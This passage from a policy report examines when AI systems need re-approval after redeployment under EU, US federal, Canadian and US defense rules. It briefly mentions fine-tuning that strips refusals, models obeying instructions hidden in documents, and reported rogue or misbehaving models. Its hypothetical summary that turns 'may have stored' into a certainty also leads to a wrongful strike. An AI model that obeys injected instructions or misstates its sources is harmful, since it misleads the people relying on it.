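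EU law can require a fresh assessment when an AI system leaves military service but not when it enters. The Act leaves the decision to move a system into military service to national governments, which may not have rules of their own.

### Modified general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Model providers have duties such as preparing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on their models. A company that retrains someone else's model might take on these duties, but one that only connects its product to the model does not.

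The Act does not specify how much retraining makes a company the provider of the modified model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. A company above the threshold has provider duties only for the modification, so it might add details of its new data and methods to the original documentation, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

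Few redeployments will come near the threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Suppose a developer trained a model on 5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and a benefits agency trained it further on 1 billion tokens from case files. The agency would use about one five-thousandth of the original computing power.

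Computing power is a convenient measure but a poor guide to what has changed, because even a short round of training can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The agency could also become the provider of a high-risk system without training the model, by using it to evaluate claims. It would then have the provider's duties for the system but not for the model.

Even above the threshold, a company may avoid the model provider's duties if it uses its modified model purely for internal processes. According to CERRE, those processes must not be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A model used to decide on food aid would not qualify.

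Developers of models with systemic risk face a further trigger if they have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories give the Commission a model report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and they must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include new capabilities or tools, serious incidents, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. Signatories must also generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

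The reference to changed use covers more than most of the triggers in the developers' own frameworks, because an unchanged model could need a new report after it entered a power grid's control system. But a new report is needed only if the change undermines the case that large-scale risks are acceptable. A move to one benefits agency would hardly ever do that, so whoever provides or deploys the system there has to check the agency's use.

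### The delayed dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation changes Article 113 to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission has separately proposed changes to medical device law.

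Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amending regulation's recitals, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells a CV-ranking tool for the first time in November 2027, it could sell the unchanged tool to new employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, even if their applicants are quite different from the first employer's.

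It is less clear whether a tool remains exempt if an employer gives it a new purpose without altering its design. The new recital refers only to design, but Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which would include a new intended purpose. It would help if the forthcoming guidelines resolved this. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must bring them into compliance by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

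## Government security authorizations and rules for each use

US federal agencies have no equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment, but they may need two separate approvals before using an AI system. A security authorization is an official's decision to accept the security risk of running an information system, and other agencies can reuse much of the work behind it. An approval of use covers what one agency does with the system. People often confuse the two, probably because a security authorization takes a lot of work and looks like a general clearance. However, a service that keeps claimants' files secure can still misread their pay slips.

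Federal rules on agencies do not bind a county, so suppose that a federal benefits agency is in the same position as the county in the earlier examples. It has a cloud-based assistant for office work and wants caseworkers to use the same product on benefit claims. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, treats security authorization and approval for a particular use as separate questions. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency's inventory of AI uses has one field for whether a use has an authorization to operate and another for whether it is "high-impact". The assistant could be authorized for years before anyone carefully considers whether its use is high-impact.

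### How an agency authorizes a system

NIST's risk management framework divides a security authorization into seven steps:

1. Prepare. The agency names the responsible officials and decides which hardware, software and data the authorization will cover.
2. Categorize. It rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow if information leaked, if someone improperly changed it, or if it became unavailable. The highest of the three ratings normally becomes the rating for the whole system.
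3. Select. It chooses controls, such as encryption and access limits, from a NIST catalog. A higher rating requires more of them.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and document them.
5. Assess. An assessor tests whether the controls work.
6. Authorize. A senior official accepts or refuses the remaining risk.
7. Monitor. The agency watches for changes and new weaknesses, and the official reconsiders the decision if the risk changes.

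A redeployment is most likely to affect the second step. If the assistant had handled only published policy manuals, the agency might have given it a low rating because a leak would have done little harm. Claims contain bank details and medical records, so the rating would probably rise, and the official would have to decide again with more controls in place. But an assistant that already handled personnel files might keep its rating when it moved to claims.

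NIST's other triggers include breaches, new missions and expiry dates. An agency that monitors a system continuously can replace the expiry date with "ongoing authorization", in which the official reviews new security information at regular intervals. These reviews work well for finding new security weaknesses, but the official will not learn that the assistant does badly on claims unless someone adds error rates to the information.

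### Reusing another body's authorization

Agencies usually get commercial AI models through cloud services, which run on a company's servers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, certifies cloud services for use across the government so that each agency doesn't have to examine the same servers. Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act, agencies must presume that the assessment in a service's FedRAMP file is adequate for their own authorizations, though they can add requirements if they show a need.

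An official at each agency must still authorize its use of the service, and the agency remains responsible for its own accounts, settings and connections to other systems. The benefits agency could rely on FedRAMP's file to assess the provider's encryption, but it would have to decide for itself which caseworkers could open which claims through the assistant.

The Defense Department rates cloud services on its own scale of impact levels, based mainly on how sensitive the information is. Level 2 covers public and other less sensitive information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records. Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency gives a service a provisional authorization at one of these levels, often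 building on FedRAMP's work. The military organization that wants to use the service then needs an authorization from its own official.

An unchanged model still needs a new authorization to move from Level 4 to Level 6, because the service has to run on infrastructure approved for classified information. Two units on the same Level 6 network could use the model for quite different jobs, such as planning truck repairs and summarizing intelligence reports, without changing the level.

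FedRAMP and OMB both use the word "impact," which makes their categories easy to confuse. A FedRAMP High authorization, such as the one Claude holds, means that a service has the controls required for data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm. OMB's "high-impact" label concerns decisions that rely on AI. A service can therefore have a FedRAMP High authorization even if no agency has assessed whether the decisions that rely on it are high-impact.

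### From permission to notice

Under FedRAMP's older process, cloud providers had to ask the government for permission before making significant changes to a certified service. In February 2026, FedRAMP generally allowed providers to switch to giving notice instead.

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says that needing permission had been one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their products. FedRAMP also wanted to reduce agencies' workload and get them the latest capabilities without undue delay. A 2024 OMB memorandum had already called for a process that kept the government informed without requiring advance approval. FedRAMP's board voted to support wide adoption, which was optional at first.

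FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules, which date from June 24. Services seeking certification through 20x, FedRAMP's newer route, have had to follow them since July 4. The rules become mandatory for existing certifications on January 1, 2027, with a grace period. They sort significant changes into four types.

| Type of change | Examples | What the provider must do |
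|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches; extra server capacity | Give no formal notice |
| Adaptive | A large software update; a new model in an approved AI service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Replacing a critical outside service; an AI feature that affects federal data in a new way | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before, then within 5 of finishing and within 5 of completing its checks |
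| Certification class change, previously called "impact categorization" | Raising the security level of the whole service | Get a new assessment, since notice is not enough |

A notice must include the reason for the change, its effects on customers and a copy of the provider's impact analysis. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change before sending the paperwork. FedRAMP can require advance approval as part of a corrective action plan or other agreement, but the rules do not give individual agencies a veto.

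The provider also decides which type a change is. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a 2025 draft, made the provider "solely responsible" for this decision and did not require the provider to consult an outside assessor about adaptive changes. Under the current rules, providers must record their reasoning, and FedRAMP can ask to see those records. Still, a provider in a hurry has an incentive to call a change adaptive, because a transformative change means waiting at least six weeks.

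The new process moves some of the risk to agencies. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2026), an earlier 2026 version of the rules, says that officials who authorize cloud services should account for the risk that providers will change them. An official who authorizes a service is therefore accepting future changes to it as well as its current state.

This is probably a good tradeoff for security, because a slow approval can leave a known weakness open and the provider usually understands its own servers better than its customers do. It is harder to justify for changes in a model's behavior, because the provider rarely knows how each agency uses the model's answers. A new model could be more secure and better on average, but worse at reading one agency's forms.

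### Replacing the model or giving it tools

FedRAMP gives "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, provided that this does not expose federal customer data to new services. It does not mention replacing a model, but swapping in a newer model from the same developer on the same servers would most likely be adaptive too. Even weekly model updates would probably not count as routine, because the examples of routine changes include replacing a faulty component with a better version that runs "in the exact same way", which would be hard to claim for a new model.

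The benefits agency might therefore hear about a new model up to two weeks after caseworkers had begun using it. The agency could not compare the old and new models before the switch unless its contract gave it more time, as GSA's AI clause may.

If the new model came from another company and claim files had to pass through that company's servers, the change would probably count as transformative. The agency would then have at least 30 business days' warning, enough time to run a modest test if it had already prepared one.

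Giving the model tools is harder to classify. A feature that let the assistant open claim files and send letters would affect federal data in a new way, so it would probably be a transformative change. If the assistant could already read those files and the provider only added a better search function, the change might be adaptive. If the provider included the tool from the start and left each agency to switch it on, the service has not changed and the provider owes no notice, so the agency's own security official would have to consider the wider access.

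The rules on use cover whether caseworkers should let the assistant send a letter rejecting a claim, which none of these classifications would settle.

### When a use is high-impact

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets the rules for each use of AI at most federal agencies. OMB does not appear to have amended it. The memorandum excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk management practices.

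Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, health or safety, or their access to services such as housing, credit and government benefits. Significant effects on critical infrastructure, public safety or strategic assets also count. The test applies to each use, so the same assistant can be high-impact in one office and not in another.

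OMB presumes that some uses meet the definition when the agency relies on the output in this way, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, deciding eligibility for benefits and detecting benefit fraud. The benefits agency's new use would be on this list, but its meeting summaries would not. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse the official's decision at any time.

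In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. It argued that the output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting it. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that OPM thought agencies had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarize and recommend individual applicants, and strongly influence who got the job, without being subject to the extra safeguards for high-impact AI.

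OPM's argument has some support, because under M-25-21 AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result. But the memorandum also says that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, and the phrase "a principal basis" means that a decision can have more than one. As with the EU's rules, much depends on whether a recruiter reads every application or only those the AI ranked highest.

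A use can therefore become high-impact without any change to the software. If the benefits agency halved its staff, caseworkers who used to check each pay slip might start accepting the assistant's figures. The written explanation for treating the use as low-risk would then be wrong, but probably only someone who knew how caseworkers spent their time would notice.

### What the agency must do first

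Before starting a high-impact use, an agency must test the AI and complete an impact assessment. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in practice. An agency without access to the model itself can send it questions and check the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The benefits agency could run the assistant on several hundred old claims and compare its output with decisions that experienced staff had checked.

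OMB requires the impact assessment to cover:

- the purpose of the use and its expected benefits compared with the agency's existing process;
- whether the data and the model are suitable for that purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- the costs and expected savings;
- when and how the agency will reassess the use;
- comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system.

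The person who accepts the risk must then sign it. This signature resembles the sixth step of a security authorization but covers a different risk. The agency must also train staff, monitor the results, provide suitable human oversight, collect feedback and give people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply these practices to uses already under way. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies it contacted. The VA reported on its practices for 90 high-impact uses and retired or pulled back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every noncompliant use. The Justice Department and several other agencies had not posted updated inventories.

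Some agencies instead changed how they classified a product. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. This may be correct if staff use them only for ordinary office work. The VA, by contrast, has agreed to evaluate its own version of Copilot as high-impact because clinicians use it for patient care. Because offices use the same product differently, a single classification cannot be right for all of them.

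### When to reassess, and who can waive the rules

M-25-21 comes closer than most rules to naming redeployment as a trigger. Agencies must state in each impact assessment what reassessment will follow a "significant modification", which OMB defines as including significant changes to "the context, scope, or intended purpose" of the AI's use. A change counts if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Under that definition, the benefits agency could not rely on its test of the AI on meeting summaries to justify using it to check claims.

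The definition is better than the requirement attached to it. Each agency decides what reassessment to carry out. The requirement also refers to modifications of "an underlying AI system", so an agency could argue that it does not cover a new use of identical software. That argument conflicts with the definition, and a new high-impact use would still need an impact assessment before it begins.

The requirement to reassess is also of little use for systems that began as ordinary office tools. Their first use was not high-impact, so there is no impact assessment to update, and someone has to recognize that the new use needs one. The inventory may not show the change, because OMB lets agencies make a single entry for common uses such as summarizing long reports or writing first drafts. Agencies must list any high-impact use separately, but the single entry could stay the same while caseworkers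 gradually started using the assistant to summarize claims.

Another complication is that OMB wants agencies to share AI models, code and performance assessments. It also encourages them to streamline approvals for closely related uses in similar settings with similar risks.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) included similar language on sharing in a directive that took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a danger in this. Bowman expects one part of DHS to adopt a model that another part reviewed for a different mission, even though the original privacy and civil rights analysis may not fit the new one. An agency could avoid this by sharing the test results along with a description of the data and users behind them, and by requiring the new office to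 sign its own risk acceptance.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of M-25-21's practices for a specific use, and cannot delegate this power. The officer must explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary where the law allows, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The officer must reconsider the waiver if the conditions or context of the use change significantly, so it does not automatically carry over when a system is redeployed.

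Waivers were rare as of April 2026, according to FedScoop. They may become more common, and OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* includes sample wording for agencies seeking a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still follow the practices where they can. People should be able to opt out when possible.

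The DHS directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on certain uses. Bowman objects that no privacy or civil rights office has to review these waivers and that they have no end date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's limits should still apply to high-impact uses. This requirement may not protect bans that exist only in the DHS directive.

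### Writing changes into contracts

An agency can retest a new model only if its vendor lets it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and renewals of older contracts since then. It again excludes national security systems.

Before they buy an AI system, agencies must consider its foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, decide whether any is likely to be high-impact. If the benefits agency expects caseworkers to use the office assistant on claims later, it should, where practicable, tell bidders about that use. It could then ask for the information it needs for an impact assessment while vendors are still competing for the contract.

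The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent tests, the agency must choose its own data and match it as closely as possible to the data in actual use. The vendor should not be able to see the test data, so that it cannot tune its system to the test. Testing this way also helps detect the distribution shifts discussed earlier.

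M-25-22 is weaker on changes by the vendor. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should also consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Neither term is mandatory, so an agency could comply with the memorandum and still have a vendor change its assistant's model and enable it to send email without notice.

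M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products that include AI but are used mainly for other purposes. A word processor that starts suggesting text would probably be exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI features would probably be covered. An exempt product can still be put to a high-impact use. If caseworkers used the word processor's AI to assess claims, M-25-21 could require an impact assessment even though M-25-22 had not required the contract to include testing rights.

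M-25-22 requires AI systems that operate as agency information systems to have an authorization to operate before deployment. A well-written contract would therefore cover both approvals, but the agency would still have to get each separately.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its threshold for coverage is lower than the US one. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it gives an official a summary of a client's information to help determine eligibility, even if the official makes the final decision. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients and tools that filter résumés.

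Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into use. They must also review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope of use changes, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

The scope guide's list of significant changes includes upgrading a system's analytical capabilities, changing the population it affects, and using it for another service, such as when one department gives it to another. Security patches, minor retraining, and moving the system unchanged to a different host do not count. The list determines when systems from before April 2020 come under the directive. Newer systems need an updated assessment after significant modifications.

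| Event | FedRAMP | M-25-21, if the use is high-impact | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider moves large amounts of government data to a new data center | Advance notice of a transformative change | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| The provider replaces the model on the same servers | Probably notice after an adaptive change | Reassessment if earlier evaluations become misleading | Updated assessment if analysis or functioning changes significantly |
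| The agency uses the unchanged system for a different benefit | Nothing | Impact assessment before the new use begins | Updated assessment |

The Canadian assessment turns the answers to 65 risk questions into a score of up to 169 points. Only 32 of those points come from questions about the system and its algorithm. The other 137 concern the project, the decision, the data and the possible effects on people, so the score can change a great deal when the same software moves to another department.

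Another 41 questions cover measures to reduce risk, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the 75 points for these measures can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score falls into one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale.

Suppose a department scores 90 risk points and 60 points for its protective measures. The deduction for those measures leaves 76.5 risk points, or 45% of the maximum, which is Level II. The department then lends the system to a second department with the same risk score. The second department has no good way for people to challenge decisions and earns only 55 points for its measures, so it gets no deduction and its score is 53%, or Level III.

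The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets different requirements for four levels of automated decisions. In the version available in early 2024, a system could make Level II decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a person had to make the final decision, and the department's deputy head, its most senior official, had to approve the system. Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers outside the department. The government has since amended the directive but kept the four levels.

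US agencies have no such graded approval under M-25-21, and officials within each agency decide whether to accept the risk. A Canadian department that cannot meet a requirement must also explain why to a government-wide review board, whereas a US agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

Canada's rules have gaps too. They do not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, and departments are only encouraged to follow them for national security systems. Under the scoring instructions, departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the correct one. A department that borrows a system may know little about its training data or design, so its ignorance could lower the risk score when it most needs to investigate.

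## Defense reviews and the push for faster fielding

OMB's rules on high-impact uses do not cover national security systems, so they no longer apply to a language model that moves from a benefits agency to a military intelligence unit. The Defense Department has its own review for changed missions and conditions, which is stricter than the civilian rules in some respects. But it applies only to weapons, and mainly to those that choose their own targets.

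### Which weapons need senior review

The review comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by early September, but the department does not appear to have published one.

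Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen, though it may find and rank candidates.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before fielding, the officials verify that tests covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, that operators are suitably trained, and that lawyers have finished their review. They also check that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's "operational environment, data inputs, and use".

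| Military use | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles on its own | Two senior reviews, testing and a legal review |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Testing and a legal review |
| A homing missile fired at a target that a person selected | Testing and a legal review |
| An AI agent that attacks computer networks | Nothing |
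| An unarmed surveillance drone | Nothing |
| A language model that summarizes intelligence | Nothing |

The ship's gun is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed vessel against objects, under supervision, when an attack may leave no time for a person to pick each target. The directive doesn't cover the last three uses, though other military rules may.

### When a changed weapon needs another review

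A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new senior reviews if changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. All of these except the algorithms are part of the deployment setting, not the software. If the department adapted a drone approved for attacking tanks in open desert for use in a city, it would almost certainly have to review the drone again. Even a new opponent with better decoys could require another review.

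The rule refers to "modified versions" and "variants", which, as in the EU's AI Act, leaves some doubt about whether it covers unchanged systems. But the directive also requires commanders to use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and approval, so a commander who sent the unmodified desert drone into a city would probably break that duty. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, such as letting the ship's gun choose targets on shore, even if no one has altered the weapon.

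Retesting covers more weapons than senior review does, because it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, the department must test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a mode for searching without a radio link, testers may have to examine that state separately. The military organization that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or environment call for more tests.

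The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a loophole. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

It is hard to judge how well the senior review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. This may be because no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethal force, or because the department had granted waivers. The department has disclosed little since then about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

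### Legal review of new and modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The answer can depend on the setting, since a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in a crowded town might still be lawful against ships at sea.

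The article does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, includes weapons that a state is acquiring for the first time, even if other armies have used them for years, and existing weapons that a state modifies in ways that alter their function. On this reading, an army that buys another country's drone cannot simply adopt the seller's legal opinion. It is less clear whether repurposing a weapon without modifying it requires a review, though a new way of using an old weapon could count as a new method of warfare.

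The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the acquisition, procurement or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Unlike the trigger for senior review, this one has no threshold for the size of the modification. Practice elsewhere varies widely, since Article 36 prescribes no procedure and does not oblige states to publish their findings. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a formal review process.

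Countries also use different standards for human control. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An ally receiving an American system would have to decide whether controls that met the US standard also meet its own.

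Article 36 might cover some software that Directive 3000.09 does not, because "means or method of warfare" is a broader phrase than "weapon system". A program that recommends targets is a plausible example. The case would be much harder to make for a general-purpose model when an army first installs it to summarize documents.

### From a summary to a strike

Suppose an intelligence unit uses a commercial language model to condense several hundred reports a day. In one report, a source who left the area two years ago says that a militia "may have stored" rockets in a warehouse. In the model's summary, the militia stores rockets there. An analyst adds the warehouse to a list of possible targets, a second officer finds nothing to contradict the entry, and a commander approves a strike. The missile hits the warehouse as intended, but the rockets were removed long ago and a family business now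 occupies the building.

Nobody in this example has broken Directive 3000.09. The missile needed no senior review because a person selected its target, and it performed as it had in tests. The model is not a weapon system, so the directive did not require anyone to review it or to measure how often it drops the word "may".

The result could have been different if engineers had built the same function into the missile's control software. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking those targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so the department would have had to test them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that AI already advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon, and that it is unclear where such AI falls under the current definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat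 the software that connects these steps as a weapon system itself. The software would then need testing and legal review, but under the present exemptions it would not need senior review as long as a person still chose the target.

The human decision is supposed to catch errors like the one about the warehouse. But the commander sees a summary that agrees with the target list, and may not know that the list came from the summary. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September congressional hearing doubted that human approval is enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

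People also make such mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to show the enemy in one place. Ramos authorized fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the sources, but argues that machines should not make the lethal decision. A summarizing tool could preserve such contradictions or smooth them over, and a unit can test which it does before relying on it.

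### The January 2026 strategy

Such tests now compete with a policy of much faster adoption. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (also the Defense Department's name since September 2025) issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). It was one of three that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

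In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered four changes that bear on re-approval:

- The department's AI office must arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute.
- Offices must reuse one another's security authorizations more quickly.
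- Contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which meant by July 8.

The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they slow down fielding. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum requires the department to measure deployment speed, usage and effects on the mission, but not error rates. The only benchmark it requires for the models themselves is for "objectivity".

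The planned uses range from office work to combat. One project, GenAI.mil, would give three million staff access to leading models at all classification levels. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The 30-day target applies to both, although a mistake in a target file could do far more harm than one in a travel claim.

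The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the board could perhaps waive parts of it, including the testing duties that still apply when senior review is waived. It is unclear whether the board's general power would override the directive's rule that only the deputy secretary can waive senior review.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The board could not waive a review required by law. The draft would also create a repository of system failures and near misses, and would have the department's operational test office check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's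 version of the bill left more to the department, and Liang considered final passage of the Senate language uncertain.

The "any lawful use" term removes a different kind of check, the limits in a supplier's usage policy. The department and Anthropic fell out over those limits in February. Under a contract that allows every lawful use, a unit can move a model from logistics to target analysis without asking the supplier, which might have been the only party to object.

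### What the June 2026 documents require

President Trump signed two further documents in June. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads them as a turn toward caution, prompted partly by rogue behavior by advanced models. Some passages support that reading, but neither document requires a review when a commercial model moves into a military setting.

The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly concerns hacking. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers of the most capable models could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing and sets no test for military use. Early access could still help indirectly if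 the terms allowed military testers to start work before the 30-day deployment clock began.

NSPM-11, signed on June 5, goes further by requiring national security agencies to put in place "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to assure the reliability and security of their AI. In engineering, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs. A model could pass verification because its summaries have the right length and format, but fail validation because they mislead targeting officers.

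The duty covers AI systems across the national security agencies, so they cannot adopt a commercial model without any testing. But the memorandum does not specify who tests, how much, or whether each new use needs its own tests. A department could argue that one general evaluation before purchase was enough for every unit that later used the model.

Two other provisions could matter more. One requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's "knowledge and approval". This is a stronger re-approval trigger than FedRAMP's rule for civilian cloud services, which usually requires only notice. But it covers changes by the vendor, not a unit's decision to use an unchanged model for a new purpose.

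NSPM-11 also called for a policy on AI in national security systems by September 3, which should be as consistent with OMB's M-25-21 as is "appropriate". OMB's definition of a significant modification includes changes to context, scope and intended purpose. If the new policy adopts that definition, it would come close to making a move into military use a trigger for re-approval. But officials could decide that this civilian definition is not appropriate for the military.

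But the same memorandum also requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to revise their purchasing to bring them in quickly. They had until early October to do that and to submit standard test methods for review. NSPM-11 also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on national security AI and its associated guidance, a change that DefenseScoop describes as reversing multiple oversight requirements.

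### Speed and review

The department has good reason to dislike its old pace. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). By the time analysts could use the model, the public was using better ones. Such a delay would give an advantage to an opponent who updates software every month, and soldiers may die because they lack a tool that already exists. If AI could have shown Ramos that the sources conflicted, keeping it out of the field would also have done harm.

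Delaying the move to a newer model can also reduce safety. An old model may lack fixes for known weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document, a serious fault in a system that reads captured files. Newer models may also misbehave less, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation. But newer models are not safer in every respect, and Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment this year.

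The strongest reason for review is that a military error may kill someone, and nobody can reverse a death on appeal. In a letter to Hegseth about the pending update to the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that compressing testing or limiting commanders' judgment could endanger American troops, allies and others.

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. A family that loses its food aid can complain, and a reporter can count similar complaints. By contrast, the owner of the warehouse will probably never learn that a language model was involved, and the unit may not find out what was inside. Incident triggers therefore work poorly. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, adds that responsibility is spread across designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes assigning specific duties to named people.

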